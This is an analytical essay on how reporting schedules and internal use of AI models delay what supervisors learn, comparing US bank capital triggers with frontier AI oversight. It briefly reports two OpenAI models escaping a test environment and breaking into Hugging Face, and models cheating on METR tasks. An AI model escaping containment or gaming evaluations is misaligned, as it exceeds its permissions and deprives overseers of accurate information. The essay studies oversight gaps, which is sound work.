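# How reporting schedules and the internal use of AI models delay what supervisors know

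## Background: triggers, supervisors and the time between them

A US bank has until about the end of April to tell its supervisor how much capital it held on 31 March. An AI developer can use a new model for its own coding and research for weeks before any public authority hears of it. Governments want to be able to step in when something goes wrong at either company, but their information can be weeks out of date.

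A supervisor is a public body that gathers information about a company and can direct it to change its conduct. Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that the idea developed in banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level, look at new products before they go on sale and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Many of their rules work through a trigger, a threshold on some indicator that, when crossed, obliges or entitles the supervisor to act. Two lags delay the supervisor's response. The information lag runs from a change inside the company to the supervisor learning of it, and the decision lag runs from learning to acting. The lead time is the time left after both lags before the harm occurs.

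A bank supervisor learns about a bank from reports and examinations. The main report is the Call Report, a standard statement of condition and income that every insured US bank files each quarter. All banks report on the same dates and in the same format, but each fills in its own report. In an examination, supervisory staff study the bank's records and question its managers, so they can look at particular loans and the people who approved them as well as the totals. Supervisors examine most banks only from time to time, but keep a team of examiners at each of the largest banks all year.

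### Prompt corrective action

The best-known trigger in US banking is based on a bank's capital, the difference between what it owns and what it owes. This shareholders' stake absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures deposits. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that weak capital ratios alone did not justify a cease-and-desist order against a bank. That November, Congress responded by giving regulators clear authority over capital levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

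During the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among deposit-taking lenders in the 1980s and early 1990s, regulators often had the power to act but held back, and critics blamed them for the cost. Congress therefore passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, which created a system called prompt corrective action. Regulators must sort banks into five categories by capital and take harsher measures as a bank falls into lower categories. The system's stated purpose, in the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*, is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the deposit insurance fund.

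The categories use several ratios because capital varies in quality and assets vary in risk. Common equity tier 1, the strongest form of capital, consists mainly of common stock and retained earnings. Tier 1 adds certain preferred shares with no maturity date, and total capital adds weaker items such as subordinated debt. Three of the ratios divide these amounts by risk-weighted assets, a sum in which safer assets count for less. A Treasury bond counts at 0 per cent of its value, most first mortgages at 50 per cent and most corporate loans at 100 per cent. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by unweighted total assets, in case the risk weights are wrong. The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, the current text of the Federal Reserve's rule.

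| Category | Total capital ratio | Tier 1 ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
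| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet all four ratios to stay in either of the top two categories. Some of the largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio. Qualifying banks with less than $10 billion in assets may instead choose to meet a single, higher leverage ratio, which regulators lowered from 9 to 8 per cent in 2026.

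A bank that slips from well capitalized to adequately capitalized faces little more than limits on the deposits it takes through brokers and the interest it may offer. The restrictions are much heavier if it becomes undercapitalized. It then may not pay dividends or management fees, and it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. It may grow its assets only under narrow conditions, and it needs approval to buy another firm, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

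A significantly undercapitalized bank also needs approval to pay its senior executives more than their recent average. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. Its staff manual, *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), lists further measures for this stage. By default, the agency must at least make the bank raise new capital, restrict its dealings with affiliates and cap the interest it pays on deposits. It can also order the bank to shrink or to dismiss directors. The same rules apply to an undercapitalized bank that fails to produce an acceptable plan. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, it needs permission for any material transaction outside its usual business and must generally stop paying its subordinated debt after 60 days. The FDIC may eventually close it and sell what is left.

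Supervisors can also move a bank to a lower capital category even if its capital has not fallen. If they find the bank in an unsafe condition, or if it has not corrected a poor examination rating in an area such as management or liquidity, they may treat it as though it were one category lower, but never as critically undercapitalized. The bank normally gets 14 days to respond, a hearing may follow up to 30 days after the bank asks for one, and the FDIC then has up to 60 days after the record closes to decide.

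### Leading and lagging indicators

The restrictions on an undercapitalized bank begin when it has notice of its capital category. The FDIC treats a bank as having notice once it files a Call Report, or receives a final examination report, that places it in that category. Congress evidently saw that the restrictions depend on these reports. Its aims for bank accounting, set out in a neighbouring section of the code titled *Accounting objectives, standards, and requirements*, include reporting capital accurately and making prompt corrective action easier.

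Suppose a bank has $1 billion of risk-weighted assets and $85 million of total capital, a ratio of 8.5 per cent. A loss of $6 million would lower the ratio to about 7.9 per cent and put the bank in the undercapitalized category. If the loss comes in the first week of April, the report that reaches the supervisor at the end of the month will still show the 31 March ratio of 8.5 per cent, which is correct for that date but does not trigger the rule.

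Faster reports would help only up to a point, because capital itself responds late. A leading indicator moves before the trouble it is supposed to warn of, and a lagging indicator moves afterwards. When a bank has lent badly, borrowers first fall behind on payments, then earnings weaken, and eventually the bank writes down the loans. Capital drops only after that. A supervisor relying on the capital ratio would therefore learn of the trouble late, even with perfect daily figures.

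The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, had made this point before the 1991 law took effect. In *Bank Supervision*, it found that capital was typically a lagging indicator, and judged that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. By the time GAO reviewed the rule in *Bank Regulation* (2011), more than 300 insured institutions had failed since 2007, at a cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. GAO reported that every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for lack of capital had cost the fund money. As a share of assets, those losses were about the same as the losses at failed banks that had never been through the process.

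This evidence is damaging, but less so than it appears, because the comparison covers only banks that failed. It leaves out any bank that raised capital in time because the rule forced it to, and regulators told GAO that the rule did encourage banks to do this. The more useful finding is that measures of asset quality and liquidity (how readily a bank can meet demands for cash), which the trigger did not use, were important predictors in GAO's statistical models of failure one to two years ahead. These measures were also better at identifying the banks that failed without ever going through prompt corrective action.

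GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers of this kind. Regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023) reports that GAO was still urging this in April 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. The five categories in force in 2026 are still based only on capital. One reason for caution is that an additional trigger might be hard to put into practice, as GAO acknowledged. Another is that regulators who learn of problems early may still not act early. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulatory watch list before they failed, for over a year on average.

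### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It passes through several stages that affect what an authority can know about it. The company first trains the model, using large amounts of computing power to adjust its internal parameters on text and other data, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Staff test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, sometimes with outside help. The company may then start using the model internally. It may later release the model to customers or the public, and after release it keeps changing the model through further training, new tools and new versions.

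Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when a system exists but is not yet operational, and from external deployment, when customers or the public have access. An internally deployed model is already producing value, and it may have fewer restrictions than the public version will have. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model read proprietary code, change experimental code or launch training runs.

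In practice, the stages overlap. Staff can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without anyone deciding on a particular day to deploy it, and some may keep training and testing it while colleagues use it. Different teams may also end up using different variants. This makes it hard to say when an authority should have heard about a model. Release is far easier to write into a rule, and it triggers many legal duties to inform.

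Releasing a model also produces information without the company having to disclose it. Users complain, researchers run their own tests, journalists write about it and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper's central observation is that internal deployment produces none of this information, so an authority depends on what the company chooses or is required to disclose.

The distinction between leading and lagging indicators also applies to AI, though less precisely. The computing power planned for a training run is among the earliest possible indicators, since the company knows it before the model exists, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Test results come later and are more informative, provided the tests keep up with changes to the model. An incident report is a lagging indicator because something has already gone wrong. Nobody has yet found an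 AI equivalent of the capital ratio, a single figure that every company calculates in the same way and that has fixed consequences.

### The authorities an AI company may tell

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to a supervisor in the banking sense. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to call for documents and information, evaluate models and demand access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers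 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the new powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

Powers to demand information are most useful to supervisors who know what to ask about. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The break-in happened before the enforcement powers took effect, so it shows how such news ordinarily reached the EU until then, but it doesn't test those powers.

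California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower role. State law requires large developers to send it incident reports and periodic summaries of the risks of internal use. Most authorities have no such legal right to information, but Kwon and Casper point out that the office has no independent way to check what companies write. New York has a similar law and also requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks.

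The US federal government relies on companies to share their models voluntarily with its testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Under an executive order of June 2026, the scheme remains voluntary, but the National Security Agency also has a role. The agency's director sets the standard for which models the government asks to see before release and also decides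 which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this overlap.

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget and tests models in depth. But the British government set it up without statutory powers, so, like CAISSI, it depends on companies' consent for access. Both bodies can learn a great deal about a model and advise the company that built it, but they cannot order the company to stop using it, so neither is a supervisor in the full sense.

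A bank supervisor knows which banks exist and when each report is due, so a missing Call Report is a warning. No authority keeps a comparable list of the models running inside AI companies, so no missing report alerts supervisors to a model that nobody has disclosed. This matters more when danger can build quickly. A three-month wait may do little harm when a loan book deteriorates over two years, but a great deal when a model's abilities or permissions change within weeks. Reporting schedules and internal deployment both reduce the warning time supervisors have.

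## The arithmetic of a late warning

Four waits separate a change inside a company from a supervisor's response. The first lasts until the next reference date, which is the date a report describes, and is at most the reporting interval T. The company then prepares and sends the report, which takes the filing delay d. The supervisor's staff take time v to read and verify it, and those in charge take time r to decide what to do. The information lag is the sum of the first two waits, and the decision lag is v + r.

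Suppose a supervisor receives reports every T days, each arriving d days after its reference date, and an indicator crosses its threshold at a random moment and stays beyond it. The supervisor learns of this after d days if the crossing comes just before a reference date, and after up to T + d days if it comes later in the cycle's wait for the next one. Every lag in that range is equally likely, so the average is T/2 + d. For quarterly reports, T is 91 days. With d at 30 days, roughly the time a US bank has to file its Call Report, the lag averages 75.5 days and is 121 days at worst.

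Estimating v and r is harder. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its standard test on a new model, because runs fail and staff must check for cheating. Harder questions take longer. Early in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress by AI, which it defines as roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. By then, METR staff had spent months investigating that acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the staff's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. For r, the FDIC's procedure for moving an unsafe bank down a capital category can last more than three months if every step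 takes until its deadline. The examples below assume 14 days for v and 30 for r, both of which are fairly optimistic.

If harm would follow the crossing after H days, and the next reference date is w days after the crossing, the lead time is H − (w + d + v + r). If H is 180 days, the supervisor acts between 15 and 106 days before the harm. If H is 120 days, the average lead time is still positive, at half a day, but the supervisor acts after the harm in almost half of cases.

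### The chance that harm comes first

Usually nobody knows H. The simplest way to allow for this is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that harm which has not yet happened has the same small chance h of happening each day. The chance of getting through a lag of L days unharmed is then exp(−hL). Averaging over all lags from d to T + d gives the chance that harm comes before the report:

1 − exp(−hd) × (1 − exp(−hT)) / (hT)

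The factor exp(−hd) is the chance of getting through the filing delay without harm, and the fraction is the average chance of getting through the wait for the reference date without harm. If h is 1/365, so that harm comes a year after the crossing on average, the quarterly schedule gives about an 18 per cent chance that harm comes before the report is filed. Replacing d with d + v + r gives the chance that harm comes before the supervisor acts, which is 28 per cent.

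More frequent reports lower both figures, but only so far:

| Reporting interval | Average information lag | Average time until action | Chance of harm before report | Chance of harm before action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91 days | 75.5 days | 119.5 days | 18% | 28% |
| 30 days | 45 days | 89 days | 12% | 22% |
| 7 days | 33.5 days | 77.5 days | 9% | 19% |
| 1 day | 30.5 days | 74.5 days | 8% | 18% |

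Going from quarterly to daily reports saves 45 days on average, but the other 74 days of delay, spent on filing, reading and deciding, remain. Daily reports to a supervisor that takes 44 days to read and decide leave about the same risk as quarterly reports to one that acts immediately. Monthly reports achieve about two thirds of the reduction that daily reports do.

Assuming a constant hazard simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is probably wrong for both banks and AI companies. A weak bank tends to get weaker, so the formula may overstate the risk in its first weeks below a threshold and understate it later. An AI agent with new permissions might do most of its damage in the first days, before staff have learned how it fails. In that case, even a short lag would cover most of the dangerous period.

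### Age of information

Network engineers measure this kind of staleness by the age of information, which is the time since the newest update received was generated. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser introduced the measure in a 2012 conference paper, *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?* Their work grew out of safety messages that cars send each other about their position and speed. The age rises by a day each day and drops whenever a newer update arrives, so its graph looks like the teeth of a saw.

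Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, derive the average age from the area under the sawtooth graph. If Y is the interval between updates and d the delay of each, the average age is (E[Yd] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y], where E stands for an average. With a fixed interval T and a fixed delay d, the average reduces to T/2 + d, and the age peaks at T + d just before each new update arrives. The information lag has the same average and maximum on a regular schedule, although age runs from the last reference date to today and the lag runs from a crossing to the next report's arrival.

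The engineering work adds that the reading time v may depend on T, which the table above leaves out. Updates sent as fast as possible pile up in a queue, and the recipient works through old ones while newer ones wait. Yates and colleagues point out that sending fewer updates can make the recipient's information fresher.

A small supervisor could run into the same trouble. *The Age of Information* (Yates and Kaul, 2016) gives a formula for the average age of the latest processed update when updates arrive at random times and take random times to process. For a single company, it is the average reading time multiplied by 1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the staff's time that reports take up. This example assumes that a report takes 14 days to read on average and ignores the filing delay. With one report every 91 days, a quarterly schedule, the average age is 105 days. With one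 every 28 days, it falls to 49. If reports come every 15 or 16 days and take up 90 per cent of the staff's time, it rises to 143 days, higher than under the quarterly schedule.

The remedy is to finish the current report, then read the newest and discard the rest. Under that rule, Yates and Kaul's result gives an average age of about 35 days in the busiest of the three cases. But this works only if each report gives the complete current position. A supervisor could not safely discard an unread incident report, because it may contain the only account of what happened.

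### When the indicator keeps growing

An old figure does less harm if the indicator has no trend. Yates and Kaul note that when a quantity wanders at random, its last reported value remains the best estimate, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the value's age. If the indicator is growing, the last report is predictably too low. An indicator that doubles every D days will have passed its threshold by a factor of 2^(lag/D), called the overshoot, when the supervisor learns of the crossing.

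The best-known growth rate in AI comes from METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Growth since 2023 has been faster. As of October 2026, METR's fit put the doubling time at about 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's update of 20 November added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

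With D at 129 days, the overshoot is 1.5 at the average lag of 75.5 days and 1.9 at the worst lag of 121. A model that crossed a ten-hour threshold might have a successor that handles 15- or 19-hour tasks by the time the report arrives. By the time the supervisor acts, the overshoot is 1.9 on average and 2.4 at worst. Across the whole confidence interval, the overshoot at the average lag varies only between about 1.4 and 1.7.

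Growth inside a company may differ from this public trend, and the evidence is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that it is faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The finding also does not convert directly into a doubling time for task length. But if D were half as long, the overshoot would be 2.25 at the average lag and 3.7 at the worst.

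In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues the opposite, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those observed by OpenAI and 41 times those observed by Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If D were twice as long as in METR's fit, the overshoot would be only 1.2 on average and 1.4 at worst.

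### What task length leaves out

METR's published estimates cover only public models, so they miss the models a company uses internally but has not released. Those are the models a supervisor would most need to hear about. METR also skips some releases because it lacks capacity.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR has found models do worse on messier work. In the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Cheating distorts the figures in the other direction. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs that had counted as successes, according to Metavert.

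The overshoot is also a ratio of task lengths, so it doesn't measure how much harder the longer tasks are, let alone how much more dangerous the model is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon also doesn't measure what a company has allowed the model to do, and the same model is more dangerous if it has permission to change its own training code.

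Even so, the growth rate is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This affects the overshoot formula little, because the formula needs only the doubling time, D, but it makes it harder to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

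### Lowering the threshold

A supervisor that expects an overshoot can set a lower threshold. To be sure of hearing before an indicator reaches a dangerous level X, it must set the threshold at X divided by 2^((T + d)/D). Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of 16 hours, above which METR called its measurements unreliable before the November update. With quarterly reports and D at 129 days, the threshold must be about 8.4 hours. If the supervisor also wants to act before the model reaches 16 hours, it must allow for v and r, which lowers the threshold to 6.6 hours.

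The lower threshold protects against the worst lag but disadvantages companies that happen to report promptly. If a company crosses it just before a reference date, the supervisor will act 91 days sooner than necessary. The supervisor will also restrict some companies whose models would have stopped improving before they reached 16 hours.

Measurement error also causes false alarms. Cotra cites an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both 8.4 and 16 hours lie inside that interval, so the test could not establish whether the model was above or below either threshold. For a rough estimate of how often such errors would cause false alarms, suppose that measurements scatter around the true value on a logarithmic scale, with an interval as wide as this one. A model whose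 true time horizon is 6 hours would then be measured above the 16-hour threshold about 6 per cent of the time, and above the 8.4-hour threshold about 30 per cent of the time.

That interval spans a factor of more than 12, which is much larger than the overshoot from quarterly reporting. For very long tasks, better tests may well matter more than faster reports, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the delay always makes a growing indicator look lower than it is, while measurement error can go either way and repeated tests can reduce the random part of it.

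### A model in internal use for 42 days

A supervisor may simply need to know about an internally deployed model before its release. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for 42 days, a realistic period for a frontier model, and then releases it. Suppose also that each quarterly report must list the models in internal use on the reference date, and that internal use is equally likely to begin on any day of the quarter.

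With no filing delay, the report reaches the supervisor before release if a reference date falls within the 42 days. The chance of that is 42/91, or 46 per cent. With a 30-day filing delay, the reference date must fall within the first 12 days, and the chance drops to 12/91, or 13 per cent. When the report does arrive before release under this delay, it arrives only six days ahead on average. A supervisor that needs 14 days to verify it cannot finish before release, because filing and verification together take 44 days.

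In general, if internal use lasts W days, the chance that a report arrives before release is (W − d)/T, bounded between zero and one. Shortening the filing delay helps more when the interval is also shorter, and vice versa. Monthly reports with a 30-day delay would arrive before release 40 per cent of the time, and monthly reports with no delay would always do so. But if d is at least as long as W, no report would arrive before release, however frequent the reports are.

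The assumption about random timing is the weakest part of this calculation. A company that knows the reference dates can begin internal use the day after one of them and release the model 42 days later, 48 days before the next. The chance of a report before release is then zero, even with no filing delay. To arrange this, the company would have to postpone the start by at most about six weeks. The same thing could happen without any intent to hide the model, if the product calendar follows the financial quarter. A rule that required reports to cover the whole quarter, not only its last day, would ensure that the model eventually appeared in one, but still after its release.

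The same problem affects the lag formulas at the start, which assume that an indicator stays beyond its threshold once it has crossed. If a company can bring the indicator back before the reference date, a report that describes only that date will miss the crossing, and the information lag has no upper limit. Models of sensors and queues are little help here, because they leave out the possibility that whoever reports a measurement also chooses when to take it.

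Unpredictable reference dates would remove the opportunity but lengthen the average wait, which the age-of-information formula makes easy to calculate. Suppose the supervisor chose the dates at random, with every day equally likely and the average interval still 91 days. With no filing delay, it would hear of 37 per cent of six-week internal deployments before release, compared with 46 per cent under a fixed schedule that nobody exploits. Some random intervals would be very long, and a crossing is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one, so the average wait for a reference date would double from 45.5 to 91 days. With a 30-day filing delay, the average information lag would be 121 days, as long as the worst case under the fixed schedule.

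## Quarterly bank reports and what they miss

US banks know their reference dates years ahead because the dates are always the last days of March, June, September and December. The Call Report for the second quarter of 2026 described each bank as it stood on 30 June. The FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, collect the report. They issued that quarter's instructions on 2 July in *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026). Most banks had to file by 30 July. Most banks with more than one foreign office had until 4 August, according to the timetable in the FDIC's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income for First Quarter 2026* (2026).

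Banks file electronically to a shared database, the Central Data Repository. Automated checks can catch totals that don't add up or a figure that has jumped implausibly since the last quarter, but not a loan that the bank has overvalued. The public gets industry totals later. The FDIC (2026) published second-quarter results from 4,238 banks on 25 August, 56 days after the reference date.

Banks probably spend part of the 30-day filing delay on clerical work. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Request for Information* (2025) recounts that some banks told the agencies in earlier reviews that figures do not transfer directly from their own systems to the form. The agencies asked which items take the most manual adjustment and whether newer software could help. If it could, banks might file sooner without any loss of accuracy.

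Most of the current pressure is for less reporting. Domestic banks with less than $5 billion in assets have a shorter version of the Call Report, and since 2019 those that use it have reported less in the first and third quarters than in the second and fourth. When a small bank reports an item only in June and December, the average information lag for that item is about 121 days, compared with 75.5 for an item reported every quarter. In December 2025 the banking agencies asked whether to open the short form to much larger banks and whether to collect some items less often. They would have to publish a specific proposal for comment before changing anything.

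All three versions of the report are still quarterly, and the changes that took effect in 2026 were small. The version for banks with foreign offices gained two items in the second quarter to match a revised leverage rule. The other two continue for three years without revision, according to the FFIEC (2025), the interagency council that maintains the forms.

### How the figures flag a bank

Between examinations, supervisors rely on statistical models to screen each quarter's Call Reports for signs of distress, and they put the banks that stand out on a watch list. GAO described these systems in its 2011 review of prompt corrective action and built a similar model to see how much warning the reports could give.

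GAO's model is a logit, which turns a weighted sum of ratios into a probability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance that the bank fails within a set period, each x is a ratio calculated from the bank's reports, and each b is a weight estimated from banks that failed and banks that did not. The main ratios cover capital, earnings, nonperforming loans, securities the bank could sell quickly, and large certificates of deposit, which are a costly and unstable source of funds. GAO added an index of how heavily a bank's lending is concentrated in a few sectors.

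A rise of one standard deviation in nonperforming loans raised the chance of failure over the next year from about 2.8 to 7.8 per cent, which nearly tripled the odds. By the same formula, a second rise of that size would take the chance to about 20 per cent. A rise of one standard deviation in loan concentration raised it only from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent, and holding more securities lowered it to 2.3 per cent.

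The model also identified banks that the capital rule missed. Using data for the first quarter of 2008, it estimated an average risk of failure within a year of about 20 per cent for banks that later failed without ever crossing a capital threshold, and about 3 per cent for healthy banks. GAO took most of the model's ratios from research published in the 1990s, so it didn't choose them to fit this crisis. But it estimated their weights using data from the crisis years, so the result somewhat overstates the model's predictive accuracy.

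The supervisors' own watch lists also gave early warning of most of the failures. In GAO's sample of 252 failures between the start of 2008 and September 2010, the median time from listing to failure was 631 days, far longer than the delay caused by the reporting schedule.

However, a flag is weak grounds for drastic action, because a bank with a 20 per cent chance of failing within the year still has an 80 per cent chance of surviving it. Closing or shrinking every such bank would hurt many that could have recovered, so it makes sense for supervisors to use the models mainly to decide which banks to examine next.

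### Notice between reports

A bank's capital category changes only when the bank has notice. Under section 324.402 of the FDIC's regulations, a bank has notice as of the most recent of three events: the due date of a Call Report, the delivery of a final examination report, or a written notice from the FDIC. A bank cannot delay notice by filing its Call Report late, because the first event is the due date. eCFR's *Notice of capital category* contains a parallel rule for national banks.

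If categories changed only on these occasions, a bank could keep its old category for up to four months after losing the capital that justified it. The rule therefore also requires a bank to notify the FDIC in writing within 15 calendar days of any material event that would put it in a lower category than its latest Call Report or examination report did. The FDIC then decides whether to change the category and informs the bank.

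Suppose the bank from the earlier example loses its $6 million on 6 April and so becomes undercapitalized. The report due on 30 April will not include the loss. The next report shows the bank's position on 30 June and is due on 30 July, 115 days after the loss. The event notice is due on 21 April.

Because 15 days is less than the 30-day filing delay, a punctual notice will beat the scheduled report wherever in the quarter the event falls. If a share q of crossings leads to a notice, and banks use the full 15 days, the average information lag is

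15q + 75.5(1 − q)

If q is one half, the average delay is about 45 days, the same as for monthly reports with a 30-day filing delay. If, as assumed earlier, harm follows a crossing by a year on average, the chance that it occurs before the supervisor learns of the crossing is 4 per cent with a notice and 18 per cent with quarterly reports alone. Event reports also take little work, because banks with nothing to report send nothing.

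q may be low for the most common kind of trouble, a loan book that goes bad over a year. Unlike a fraud or a failed trade, which happens on a particular day, this decline may contain no single event that pushes the bank into a lower category. A bank that reviews its loan values only at quarter-end may also find out no sooner than its supervisor would have. The bank makes the first judgement about whether an event was material, and it need not send a notice under this rule for a large loss that leaves it in the same category, such as one that cuts its total capital ratio from 14 to 10.1 per cent.

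The rule also sets no deadline for the FDIC's answer. A notice on day 15 shortens the information lag, but the restrictions don't take effect until the FDIC makes its decision and tells the bank. Once the bank submits its plan for restoring capital, the FDIC has 60 days to respond and may extend that period. With 30 days for the Call Report and 45 for the plan, the FDIC may not rule until 135 days after the reference date, even without an extension.

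### Losses that reach capital late

A report filed on time can still contain outdated values. The bank itself estimates how much of a troubled loan it will recover, and its reported capital doesn't fall until it records a loss. GAO's figures show roughly how long banks took to record losses in the financial crisis. The table below shows nonperforming loans as a share of assets. These include overdue loans, loans on which the bank has stopped counting interest as income, and foreclosed property.

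| Date | Nonperforming loans at banks that later failed | Nonperforming loans at peer banks | US banks below a capital threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2006 | 1.07% | 0.58% | 8 |
| End of 2007 | 3.18% | 1.00% | 16 |
| Mid-2008 | 5.73% | 1.48% | 33 |
| End of 2008 | 8.66% | 2.19% | 102 |
| Mid-2009 | 11.28% | 2.98% | 164 |

Bad loans at the banks that later failed tripled during 2007, yet at the end of that year only 16 banks in the country counted as undercapitalized or worse. That number passed 100 a year later. Capital therefore trailed loan quality by about a year, several times the average lag that the quarterly schedule causes. Both figures came from the same kind of quarterly filing, so a supervisor could have seen the trouble most of a year earlier by watching bad loans instead of capital.

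The table probably shouldn't be read as a forecast, because GAO sorted the banks into failures and peers afterwards, which nobody could have done in 2007.

 The watch lists are better evidence on that point, because supervisors drew them up at the time.

Few banks recovered after falling below a capital threshold. From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell below one, and 270 of them failed in that period. Of the other 299, 223 were still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 were open and in reasonable health. Another 25 banks failed without crossing a threshold first. Three regulators told GAO that banks with sudden liquidity problems often failed this way early in the crisis.

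The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected to the choice of period because troubled banks could hardly raise capital in those years, so many would have struggled under any rule. The recovery rate might indeed look better in a mild recession, but the objection does less to explain why the trigger came so late. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters of undercapitalization, and the 135 days of filing, planning and review would use up most of that time.

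Many banks also overshot the first threshold and were already well below it when the rule first applied to them. Of the 270 that crossed a threshold and failed, 69 entered the system as significantly undercapitalized and 39 as critically undercapitalized, so 40 per cent had skipped at least one category. Some of these banks may have lost capital very fast, while others may have been late to report old losses and then reported them all at once. These counts can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

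In one of GAO's eight case studies, a bank went on a watch list on 31 December 2007. Its supervisor took its first enforcement action in August 2008, almost eight months after the listing but well before the capital rule applied. The bank first fell below a capital threshold on 30 September 2009, 639 days after the listing. By then it was already critically undercapitalized, and it later failed.

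Supervisors often waited until a bank was close to failure before taking enforcement action. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days, not counting any under the capital rule. The share fell to about 22 per cent for later failures. Supervisors therefore lost much of the warning time that the Call Reports gave them by waiting to act.

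Later in 2011, a joint review by the banking agencies' inspectors general also found that reliance on capital had limited the effectiveness of prompt corrective action, along with the suddenness of the downturn, although regulators had applied it appropriately (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011).

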